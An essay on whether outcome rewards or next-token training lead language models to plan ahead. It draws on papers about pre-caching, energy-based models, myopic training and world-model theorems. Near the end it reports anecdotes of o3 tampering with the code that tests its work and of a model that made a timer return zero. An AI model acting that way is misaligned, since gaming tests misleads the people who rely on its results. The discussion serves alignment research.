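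Removing the incentive to set up a later exploit doesn't guarantee that an agent won't do it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent trained one step at a time could do so by accident, if the set-up also happened to earn a high immediate reward. Such an agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a human rater expect good results.

The chain criterion also applies to likelihood training on fixed text. The model's prediction of the tenth word affects only the penalty at that position, so no chain runs from it through the eleventh word. But if we treat the activations at position ten as the decision, chains run through attention to the penalties at later positions, with or without reinforcement learning. The theorem therefore distinguishes reinforcement learning from likelihood training only by the chains that run through the model's outputs.

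### From what training favors to what a step computes

A control incentive depends on the decision problem and its optimal policies, not on how a particular network chooses its actions. The fact that training favors outputs with good consequences does not by itself show that the computation behind each output is about those consequences. For that to follow, the network must also produce the output *because* it represents what the output will lead to, and would produce something else if it represented different consequences.

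porby's essay doesn't rely on this inference, since it measures instrumentality by a model's actions. It also observes that the boundary of a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token, isn't special. The layers inside it are already means to the token, even in a pure predictor. Calling a piece of computation a means therefore says little until we know what it is a means to and how far ahead that lies.

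In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show how the premise can fail. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep operating as before, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They generally don't count the learned policy as one, because its weights are frozen. In the two-token example, if the checker began to reward answers that start with A, further training would shift the model toward A, while a frozen copy might keep choosing B.

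A language model can respond to new information in its prompt even when its weights are frozen, so frozen weights don't settle the matter. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test of intention that uses this ability. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same chain of arrows as a control incentive, but they distinguish the two. A control incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain from controlling something, while an intention concerns why an agent chose its policy.

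They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers later put it directly in front of the trained agent, the agent ignored it and ran on to the end. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, changed its route to collect the coin. Training had rewarded both agents for reaching the coin and so had selected moves that led to it, but only the second agent's behavior depended on where the coin was.

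CoinRun shows that delayed reward needn't produce computation about the *rewarded* outcome, but the first agent may still have been aiming for a different future outcome, reaching the end of the level.

Language models can pass the test in some cases. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. But a change in behavior isn't always evidence of intention. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the instructions to teach the user, but the added remark may just have made the request look more dangerous.

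Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer some support for the missing premise. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that the agent's choices reveal how its environment works. To find the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, an experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals: making that transition happen at most k times in a series of tries, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals reveals P, much as the bets a gambler accepts reveal the bias of a coin. The error is at most

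√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11. But Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its choices need not contain any information about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment and choose some actions at random, as language models do when they sample tokens.

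These theorems apply to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, so a model that earns reward on one kind of problem may not qualify. Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A policy that stored a good action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, without looking ahead at any step.

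## The case that likelihood training already produces lookahead

A model trained only on existing text may already look ahead. If it does, an outcome reward could turn its tokens into means to an outcome without adding much foresight to the computation behind them. One argument that such a model looks ahead is based on how errors on later tokens shape a network's earlier activations during training. Another is mathematical and starts from the fact that every next-token model can also score whole texts.

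### Why activations can serve the future when outputs do not

Sometimes a model can't predict the next token well without guessing the one after it. After "For breakfast she peeled", the choice between "a" and "an" depends on whether the fruit is a banana or an orange. The loss on the article alone is enough to train the model to guess the fruit.

Losses at later positions also shape a transformer's activations at earlier ones. In Oesterheld's toy model, errors on either number train the shared component, but errors on the second number don't train the predictor of the first. A transformer's activations at position ten are like the shared component because later positions use them. Its prediction at position ten is like the first predictor because training then supplies the true token, whatever the model predicted.

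### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary language models hold a lot of information about tokens beyond the next one. Wu and colleagues had already proposed two explanations for this. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even if it is useless for the next token. Looking up the location of the Eiffel Tower while predicting "is" would be pre-caching. According to the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones. The guess about the orange is a breadcrumb, because it helps the model choose "an" and is still there when the model predicts the fruit.

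Wu and colleagues separated pre-caching from breadcrumbs with *myopic training*, in which an error at a later position can't change the activations at an earlier one. This removes the training signal for pre-caching. Breadcrumbs remain, because later positions still read the earlier activations and learn which parts to read. The *myopia gap* is how much worse the myopic model predicts than an ordinary one.

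They first tried a task that practically requires pre-caching. The network reads a sequence of random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At each position, with probability p, it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀),

and otherwise it only has to repeat xₙ. A network with two layers can do this efficiently if its first layer computes the sine of each number as it arrives, and its second layer adds up the previous ten. But no position needs the sine of its own number for its own output. A myopic network has no reason to compute that sine early, so its second layer has to handle ten sines at once.

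| Value of p | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, ordinary training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Loss, myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

These losses are prediction errors divided by p. A model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26, so at p = 1 the myopic network learned nothing useful. At p = 0.01, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine, yet the ordinary network still computed it. Wu and colleagues could read each number's sine from the activations after the first layer with a *linear probe*, a simple formula fitted to them.

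The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained four versions of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 64-token passages. The loss here is the average negative log-probability per token.

| Model | What it reads from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Activations that training also shaped for later use | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Activations that training shaped only for their own predictions | 3.40 |
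| Locally myopic | Frozen activations from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Bigram | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 3.40 − 3.28 = 0.12. Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, from 5.33 to 3.28, and the myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction. The network therefore keeps about 94 percent of the benefit of context when nothing trains it to prepare for later positions.

A small gap could still hide a large trade-off, because the ordinary model might lose a lot of accuracy on the next token and gain slightly more on later ones. The locally myopic model tests this. It can use the ordinary model's preparation and devote all its own computation to the next token, yet its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. GPT-2 therefore seems to sacrifice very little for later tokens, though it does sacrifice some. On longer texts, the myopic model predicted the first few tokens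 better than the ordinary one, then fell behind as more context built up.

Wu and colleagues then looked at larger models, using eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do, and that pre-caching becomes more important with scale.

This is an early result, and the Pythia part is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 part. Training the larger models from scratch would have needed far more text, so Wu and colleagues started from finished models and continued training them in the ordinary or the myopic way. The myopic versions had therefore already learned to pre-cache. The measured gap may be too small if they kept some of that ability, or too large if they didn't have time to adapt to losing it. Passages of 64 tokens also leave little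 room for the kind of preparation that a 300-token solution might involve.

### Later experiments on shared activations

The gap can also be large in very small models. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap of 0.76 is about six times GPT-2's, so model size can't be the only factor. Grammar doesn't explain the gap, since probes recovered parts of speech about equally well from both kinds of model.

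Rofin and colleagues identify another way useful information can appear early, which they call *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to compute something at position forty because that helps predict the next token there, it will often compute the same thing at position ten, where it doesn't help yet. Position ten then holds information that is useful later, even if no gradient from a later error reached it.

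They measured this in a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. On any turn, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but the network represents them anyway, though less accurately than the others. The loss on the next move did not measurably contribute to the representation of these squares. The losses on later moves contributed some, and shared weights seem to have contributed more.

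Rofin and colleagues removed learned features one at a time from Gemma 2, a two-billion-parameter language model from Google, and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. The features that mattered mostly for later predictions contributed less than others to a linear readout of upcoming tokens. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. I think this overstates the result, because a model can prepare for later predictions without forecasting them. In the sine task, a single stored sine is clearly there for later use, but it reveals little about the later sum.

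If the same activations have to serve both the present and the future, the two jobs may interfere with each other. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by adding an extra position after every token. The token's own position makes no prediction, and its activations stay available to all later positions. The extra position predicts the next token, and its activations are available only for the next 64 tokens. This lowered the loss at five model sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, by 0.042 for the smallest and 0.068 for the largest.

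Much of that gain comes from the extra computation. At the largest size, a control model with the same extra positions, but with both jobs still combined, achieved 0.048 of the 0.068 gain. Separating the jobs added the other 0.02, and it added about the same amount at every size. This fits Oesterheld's point that one job suffers for the other only when capacity is scarce, and it suggests that capacity is still scarce at 1.7 billion parameters.

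### Next-token models as scores for whole texts

The mathematical argument comes from Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*. Imagine a model that gives every complete text y a score R(y), and writes each text with probability

p(y) = exp(R(y)) / Σ exp(R(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. Such a model, called an *energy-based model*, takes the ending into account by construction, because it scores the text as a whole. A next-token model seems to lack this ability, since it commits to one token at a time.

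Blondel and colleagues prove that the two can express exactly the same distributions. Let q(s, a) be the next-token model's score for token a after text s, before the softmax. Define

W(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, a)),

with the sum over all tokens a, so that π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a) − W(s)). Now split the whole-text score into a contribution r(s, a) from each token. For an outcome reward, every contribution is zero except the last. The two models match if

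q(s, a) = r(s, a) + W(s′),

where s′ is the text after adding a, and W is zero once the text has ended. This is a version of the *soft Bellman equation* from reinforcement learning. It sets a token's score to its immediate contribution plus a summary of everything that could follow, in which the best continuations count most.

Adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in a text shows why this works. Each token contributes q(s, a) − W(s), which equals r(s, a) + W(s′) − W(s). In the sum, each W(s′) cancels against the −W(s) of the next token. What remains is

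log π(y) = R(y) − W(prompt),

which is the energy-based model's formula. The conversion also works in reverse, since r(s, a) = q(s, a) − W(s′) gives a whole-text score for any next-token model.

Likelihood training therefore has the same minimum loss for both kinds of model, provided that each can represent any function. In experiments with vocabularies and texts small enough to sum over every possibility, Blondel and colleagues found that both converged to the same loss at nearly the same speed.

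### The best policy under an outcome reward

Developers commonly train language models to earn reward while penalizing them for moving away from a reference model, p₀, which is usually the model they started with. With a penalty weight β, the objective is

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β E[log(π(y) / p₀(y))],

where both averages run over texts that the model writes. The second average is the *KL divergence* of π from p₀, which is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise.

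To find the best policy, define

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β log(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels p₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β E[log(π(y) / p*(y))].

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is β times the divergence of π from p*, so the objective is highest when π equals p*. The best policy multiplies each text's reference probability by a factor that grows with the text's reward. It is also a next-token model, because we can write any distribution over texts as a product of next-token probabilities.

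In the two-token example with β = 1, a success multiplies a text's weight by e, about 2.72, and a failure leaves it unchanged. Texts that begin with A have a total weight of 0.8 × (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8) ≈ 1.07, and texts that begin with B have 0.2 × (0.7 × 2.72 + 0.3) ≈ 0.44. B's share therefore rises from 0.20 to about 0.29. The overall success rate rises more, from 0.30 to 0.54, because the best policy also chooses better tokens after A and B.

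Likelihood training could reach the same policy. If the reference model writes 100 answers, and we keep all 30 successes and each of the 70 failures with probability 1/e (about 0.37), about 56 answers remain. About 16 of them (29 percent) begin with B. Likelihood training on answers filtered this way initially pulls B's score by 0.29 − 0.20 = +0.09, and the pull falls to zero when B's probability reaches 0.29. The policy gradient initially pulls B's score by +0.08, since the penalty has no effect while the model still matches the reference, and this pull also falls to zero when B's probability reaches 0.29.

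A weaker penalty moves the endpoint. With β = 0.1, B's share is about 0.47, almost exactly its share among the successful answers alone.

### Why a shared endpoint leaves a difference

However, someone scored each complete answer and discarded many of the failures, so the filtered data already depend on outcomes in a way that ordinary text doesn't. On unselected text, the target for B is still 0.20, and likelihood training doesn't push the model beyond it. The result therefore shows that the likelihood rule can produce the rewarded policy, which is a much weaker claim than that pretraining tends to produce it without such filtering.

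Penalized reinforcement learning and likelihood training can also produce different models if the network can't represent p* exactly. Reinforcement learning compares the model with p* on texts the model writes, while likelihood training compares them on texts drawn from p*. Suppose p* divides nearly all its probability equally between "heads heads" and "tails tails", and the network can't make its second word depend on its first. Likelihood training will give each word a 50% chance of being "heads", so half the answers will be mismatched. Reinforcement learning will do better by always writing "heads heads", which leaves out one good answer but avoids the mismatched ones.

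Even when a network has plenty of capacity, likelihood training and a policy gradient update it differently during training. Suppose that, partway through, the model succeeds 20 percent of the time after A but only 10 percent after B, because it is still bad at continuing from B. Leaving the penalty aside, a policy gradient will make B less likely. Samples from p* still begin with B 29 percent of the time, so likelihood training will keep moving B's probability toward 0.29 while it separately improves the continuations. Only the policy gradient makes the credit for an early token depend on how the model currently continues from it.

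The soft Bellman equation also doesn't show how a network computes its scores. Adding the same number to every token's score at one position changes W but not the probabilities. If we shift the scores so that they equal the log-probabilities, W becomes zero everywhere and the term for the future disappears, but the model writes exactly the same text. In a plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Blondel and colleagues write that a perfect next-word predictor acts "as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". This description is true of what such a model writes, but it would also fit a lookup table with the right probabilities.

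When the only reward comes at the end, the equation requires a difficult computation. Every earlier contribution is zero, so the score for the tenth token has to equal W for the text that results from adding it, and W summarizes every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴¹⁰ texts of 300 tokens, so a network can only approximate this. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence doesn't account for approximation errors or for training that fails to find the minimum.

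### Where plain next-token training falls short

A simple path-finding puzzle shows how training can fail to produce lookahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses a small version in which arrows run from 3 to 7, 7 to 2, 3 to 6, and 6 to 0. The model has to write the path from 3 to 0. It could step from 3 to either 7 or 6, and the way to choose is to find the arrow that ends at 0 and work backward.

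*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) explains why plain next-token training fails on larger versions, known as star graphs. Several long branches leave the starting point, and only one leads to the goal. During training, the model always sees the correct path so far, so after the first step it can find each later step by looking up the only arrow that leaves the current point. It soon learns this shortcut. Only the first step still requires planning, and that one token provides too weak a signal to learn from.

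Training can still adjust the hidden state at the first position to reduce later errors. But the later steps can be predicted without that hidden state, because training has already supplied the right answer to the hard part.

Thankaraj and colleagues changed only the training data, keeping the same architecture and the ordinary likelihood loss. In some examples, they copied a later stretch of the path and inserted it, between special markers, just before the first step. The table gives the share of paths that the models got right when they wrote their answers without inserting anything.

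| Branches | Path length | Guessing the branch | Plain training | Training with inserted stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.52 |

With plain training, the model did no better than picking a branch at random. On the longest paths, the new data helped only when the model first wrote out a later part of the path, which raised accuracy to up to 0.91.

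These results are consistent with Blondel and colleagues' view that the problem is reaching the minimum of the likelihood loss, not the loss itself. The training data always contain the right first step, so a model at the minimum would always choose it. But a minimum that training doesn't reach gives little reason to expect lookahead from ordinary pretraining.

Other methods change what the model has to predict. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes multi-token prediction, in which separate outputs at each position predict each of the next several tokens. The large language model DeepSeek-V3 used a modified version. On the small path puzzle, a network that had to predict two tokens at once learned to reason backward from the goal. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* reports the same pattern in a larger network on graphs with five branches.

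Next-latent prediction trains the activations more directly. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that a small extra network has to predict the next position's activations from the current ones and the next token. This pushes the activations toward a *belief state*, a summary of the past that contains everything needed to predict the future. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), next-latent prediction succeeded on every star graph tested, while multi-token prediction did not.

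*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict later tokens before it outputs the next one. At chosen positions, the model feeds its activations back as input for several rounds, and training compares each round's prediction with a later token of the true text. The model can then use these predictions to revise its next token. In a Sudoku, for example, a blank might allow either 1 or 3 until the model computes that another blank in the same row can only be 3.

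| Task | Plain next-token training | Extra blank tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (question answering) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Maze | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The models in the middle column also got extra tokens to compute with but weren't trained on later tokens, which separates the effect of lookahead from that of extra computation. On the full-size Sudoku, the extra tokens alone didn't help. On mazes, neither change helped much.

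Plain next-token training therefore produces less lookahead than a network could learn, at least where one hard choice comes before many easy tokens. These methods all strengthen lookahead without rewarding any output for what it leads to, because they take their targets from existing text.

An outcome reward might even reduce the need for hidden lookahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests whether models can learn to plan within their activations. It avoids reinforcement learning because that method usually lets a model write out intermediate steps. A model that can write the path backward from the goal before it answers doesn't have to work out the whole path before producing its first token.

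## The case that credit for outcomes need not produce planning

A network may also not need hidden lookahead if training has already determined which step to take, because the network can store the result of long-range work without being able to repeat that work.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, suggests that rewarding outcomes may not produce planning in the 2023 essay that recommends "policy" over "agent". Turner asks which kinds of training would be most likely to make a 48-layer transformer plan internally. Many people would answer "reinforcement learning", and Turner asks them to explain how. Pretraining and PPO, a common policy-gradient method, both change the weights through many small updates, so it is unclear why PPO's updates would add up to a planner if pretraining's don't.

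Turner considers five reasons for expecting reinforcement learning to produce planners and finds none of them decisive. Researchers use reinforcement learning for video games and robots, which seem to call for autonomy, but that is weak evidence about what goes on inside the networks. It can teach a simulated robot a backflip that nobody could demonstrate, but perhaps only because it supplies a training signal in more situations. A policy's behavior affects its own future training data, which might encourage chains of connected actions, though Turner calls this idea vague. In an experiment that Turner had only skimmed, training on human preferences reportedly increased signs of power-seeking. Finally, people seem to learn partly by something like reinforcement learning, and some people pursue goals.

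Even so, Turner leans toward the view that reinforcement learning is a way of "tying together pretrained cognition into agentic goal pursuit". He objects that people treat this as part of the definition of reinforcement learning, when it is an empirical claim that could be false.

### Reward as a multiplier on the update

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot earns reward for putting away trash, the update strengthens whatever in the network recognized the trash, moved toward it and put it away. In the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner makes the same point using the update formula, in which reward roughly controls the learning rate for each pair of situation and action. Turner adds in a footnote that PPO scales the update by the advantage, not the raw reward.

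Turner illustrates this with a maze. If a policy earns reward for reaching the exit, the updates strengthen computation that outputs "right" when the exit is on the right but not when a wall is there. The network therefore has to distinguish exits from walls. But if recognizing a nearby exit was enough to choose the correct turn, the update doesn't require a search through the rest of the maze.

The 2022 essay's main conclusion is that trained systems will not primarily value their reward signal. This does not settle whether they plan, since a robot could plan a careful route to the trash without caring about reward. Only Turner's account of the mechanism is relevant to planning.

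One reply is that the multiplier often carries more information than the reward. As a commenter on the 2024 essay points out, action values and advantages estimate an action's effect on all later reward. But as with B in the two-token example, the estimate gives the network no information about why the choice was good.

A more serious reply is that a simple multiplier can still produce a planner. A contributor to the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that a model-free method, which learns from reward without an explicit model of the world, may train a network to run a model-based algorithm internally. Evolution, for example, only multiplies whatever reproduces, yet it produced brains that plan. Another commenter warns that people who think policy gradients merely reweight episodes may wrongly conclude that policy gradients can never produce anything that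 optimizes.

Turner acknowledges that gradient descent can turn random weights into an image classifier, so he doesn't claim that training can only choose among finished computations. He argues that each change is local and depends on the weights already in use. Planning could therefore develop in small steps, provided the partial versions already helped.

Which computations an outcome reward strengthens depends partly on what the network could already do. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner withdraws an earlier argument because it overlooked pretraining. He had assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in reinforcement learning, so thoughts about reward could not be reinforced then. But language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. The same reasoning applies to planning. If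 pretraining has taught a model to anticipate later text, an outcome reward can strengthen that ability without having to create it.

Turner made a further concession when a commenter on his 2024 essay asked about training powerful models for a very long time on varied tasks with outcome rewards. He replied, "You train for agency, you might well get agency." His essay was about pretraining followed by light training on human preferences. The large-scale reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek R1 is closer to the commenter's case.

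### A policy that only looks things up

A small example shows how much a robot can do with stored responses. The robot starts in room 3 of five rooms in a row. Room 1 contains a key, which the robot picks up on entering, and a locked exit lies beyond room 5. The robot gets a reward of 1 for leaving through the exit and no reward for anything else.

The robot does best by moving left twice and then right five times. The first two moves take it away from the exit, and it gets the reward only on the seventh. With γ = 0.9, moving left at the start is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Moving right is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, because the robot then has to come back for the key.

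| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the key | never occurs | left | left | left | left |
| With the key | right | right | right | right | right |

A policy that consists of this table behaves perfectly by reading one cell before each move. It has no map, no record of where the exit is and no estimate of what will happen next. Training accounted for distant outcomes by crediting the first move with a reward that arrived six moves later. Every move except the last is an instrumental step, but the policy does not look ahead when it runs.

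One commenter on Turner's 2023 essay describes the learning algorithm as gathering information about its environment and producing a plan, which is the policy. On this view, running the policy carries out the plan, and the policy may become useless in a different environment.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, combines planning with stored results. It searches through possible continuations before each move, and during training its network learns to predict the moves the search selects. A commenter on the 2024 essay calls the network a cache of the search. After training, the network can produce a good move without any search. Only a study of its activations could show whether it has learned to do some searching internally.

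### Immediate grades for long-range behavior

Richard Ngo's 2020 essay arguing against myopic training considers the opposite case, in which, as in MONA, training sets γ to 0 and a supervisor grades each action immediately. The supervisor's score, M(s, a), can take the future into account.

In the five-room example, a supervisor who knows the optimal action values gives a score of 0.53 for moving left at the start and 0.43 for moving right. A system trained only on these immediate scores needs to make the same moves as one trained on the delayed reward at the exit. If planning would help one system choose between left and right, it would also help the other, and the same table of moves would be enough for both if it were enough for either.

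Ngo shows that the conversion also works in reverse, so that any set of immediate scores corresponds to a problem with delayed reward. In such a problem, the optimal action value Q* satisfies

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. To find a reward for which M is the optimal action value, put M in place of Q* and solve for R:

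R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′).

The last term is zero if the episode has ended. When we substitute this reward into the first equation, the two maximum terms cancel for any next situation, leaving M(s, a). The equation has only one solution if the scores are bounded and γ is below 1, so M must be the optimal action value. The formula corresponds to the one Blondel and colleagues use to turn next-token scores into a whole-text score, with an ordinary maximum in place of W.

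The formula recovers the original reward from the supervisor's scores in the five rooms. It gives 0.9⁶ − 0.9 × 0.9⁵ = 0 for the first move left, 0.9⁸ − 0.9 × 0.9⁷ = 0 for a first move right, and 1 − 0 = 1 for the final move through the exit.

The supervisor could also have given 1 for every move left and 0 for every move right. With γ = 0.9, the converted reward is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for a move left and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for a move right, unless the move ends the episode. Both kinds of training favor a robot that always goes left and never leaves. The converted reward is a process reward because it scores individual moves. One commenter points out that the conversion doesn't work for every set of scores if the reward may depend only on outcomes.

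The same commenter points out that even random scores have an equivalent delayed reward, and nobody would infer that a policy following random scores must be pursuing long-term goals. We therefore learn almost nothing about how a policy works by finding a delayed-reward problem that fits it.

The equivalence concerns which behavior is best, but that behavior may be much harder to find from a delayed reward than from scores for each action. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, stresses in a reply to Ngo that the supervisor's scores already assign credit to each action. Converting them into a delayed reward discards that information, so the learner has to work out again which actions deserve credit.

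Ngo's main objection to myopic training is that someone has to calculate those scores. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could learn from a simple rule about who won. A supervisor who had to grade each move immediately would have needed to understand in advance why AlphaGo's best moves were good. With delayed reward, if a system sends an email and nobody can tell whether it was good, the supervisor can give it 0 now and reward the system later, once that becomes clear.

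Shah accepts that myopic training need not lead to myopic cognition, and considers myopic cognition particularly unlikely in generally intelligent systems. He defends myopic training instead because a small mistake in specifying a delayed reward can encourage a disastrous outcome, whereas a small mistake in grading individual actions probably won't. For example, a system playing a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles to collect points, but a person grading each action would not have approved of the circling.

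Ngo doubts that this protection would survive in a capable system. He argues that if the aim is to collect berries, a useful supervisor has to approve of actions that lead to more berries, which may include gaining power. Shah expects that a supervisor more capable than the system would notice such a move and disapprove. Ngo also thinks people naturally judge actions by their outcomes, while Shah thinks people mostly follow learned habits and predict consequences only when they meet something new.

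None of this conflicts with the control-incentive theorem, which concerns what a system could gain by influencing later states, not how it computes its actions. Neither Ngo nor Shah expects the period over which training assigns credit to determine how far ahead the trained system thinks.

### When stored responses become expensive

Shah's remark about habits suggests the best reply to the stored-response view, which is that habits require more storage and training when situations multiply and change. Suppose the robot moves to a building with 20 doors, any of which may be locked. The doors can be locked and unlocked in 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and the best route can differ between them. A table needs separate entries for each combination, and training has to cover every combination to fill it in. A policy that works out a route from a map and a list of locked doors needs much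 less storage. Adding another door doubles the size of the table but gives the planner only one more fact to use.

A language model can't rely on a literal lookup table, because most prompts longer than a few words are new. The realistic alternative to planning is a stock of general habits. For example, "Call the unknown quantity x" is a good way to begin many algebra problems, and a model can follow it without knowing how any particular solution will go.

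A large number of situations therefore doesn't force a network to plan, because a short rule may be able to pick out a good step from what is already visible. In the row of rooms, "go right if you have the key, and left if you don't" replaces the whole table and works equally well with 500 rooms. But in the star graphs from the previous section, no simple feature of the starting point reveals the right branch, so a model has to trace the path or guess. Plain next-token training produced models that guessed, so training won't necessarily find planning even where it would save a lot of storage.

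Some behavior of recent models is hard to explain as a fixed response to a familiar situation. A commenter on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* reports that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, sometimes tries to "solve the task" in strange new ways that training never explicitly rewarded, such as tampering with the code that tests its work. Another commenter mentions a model that was told to speed up a function and overwrote the timer to return zero. These are anecdotes, and a general habit of looking for shortcuts might explain them, but they suggest that any stored habits are broad.

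### What a general agent's choices have to contain

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns how much a flexible policy must store, and the five rooms show why the theorem assumes an agent with many goals. Suppose the doors sometimes stick, and each move succeeds with probability p. The table above is still the best policy for any p above zero, so nobody could work out p from the table. A system can therefore pursue one distant goal optimally without storing how reliable the doors are.

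The robot can also face a choice between two other goals when it tries the door from room 3 to room 2 ten times: at most k successes, or more than k. If p is 0.7, the chance of six or fewer successes is about 0.35, and the chance of seven or fewer is about 0.62. The best robot therefore aims for "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches to "at most k" at k = 7. An observer who sees the switch can infer that p is close to 0.7.

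The theorem requires a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other. It must also succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to n steps. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only n fairly simple either-or goals, so the agent needn't be good at everything. Any δ below 1 is enough for an accurate model if n is sufficiently large, though the agent may never have to learn about very rare transitions.

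They also tested agents that did not meet the competence condition. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. At least in small environments, good average performance seems to be enough for the procedure to work.

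Cifuentes needs a stricter condition, δ below one half, for agents that choose at random, as the door example shows. The chances of "at most k" and "more than k" add up to 1, so an agent that tosses a coin between them succeeds half the time without knowing anything about the door. That is always at least half as often as the best agent.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent isn't competent enough across the goals, one can construct a different model of the environment in which the same policy would meet the competence condition. The policy's choices therefore don't reveal which model is true. The paper adds that general agents are typically near-optimal only on certain important transitions, such as bottlenecks, so the knowledge an observer can recover may be just as patchy.

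The conditions are a poor fit for a language model writing an algebra solution. The text only grows, so the model can't return to an earlier state. If its training rewarded only correct answers, the model also resembles the robot with one exit to reach. An assistant that follows many different instructions on a computer, where it can undo much of what it does, fits the conditions better.

Even where the conditions hold, a model could still rely on stored responses, and these may not take much storage. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so no table could cover all of them beyond short lengths. But the original proof needs only n of those goals for each transition, and a table could store the answers.

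### A test borrowed from animal learning

Psychologists who study animals face a similar problem. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it expects the food, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit. The rat's behavior looks the same in both cases until conditions change.

*Outcome devaluation* separates them. In experiments from the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food. They then made the food unappealing, away from the lever, by pairing it with an injection that caused nausea. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever and counted the presses without delivering any food, so that the rats couldn't learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant.

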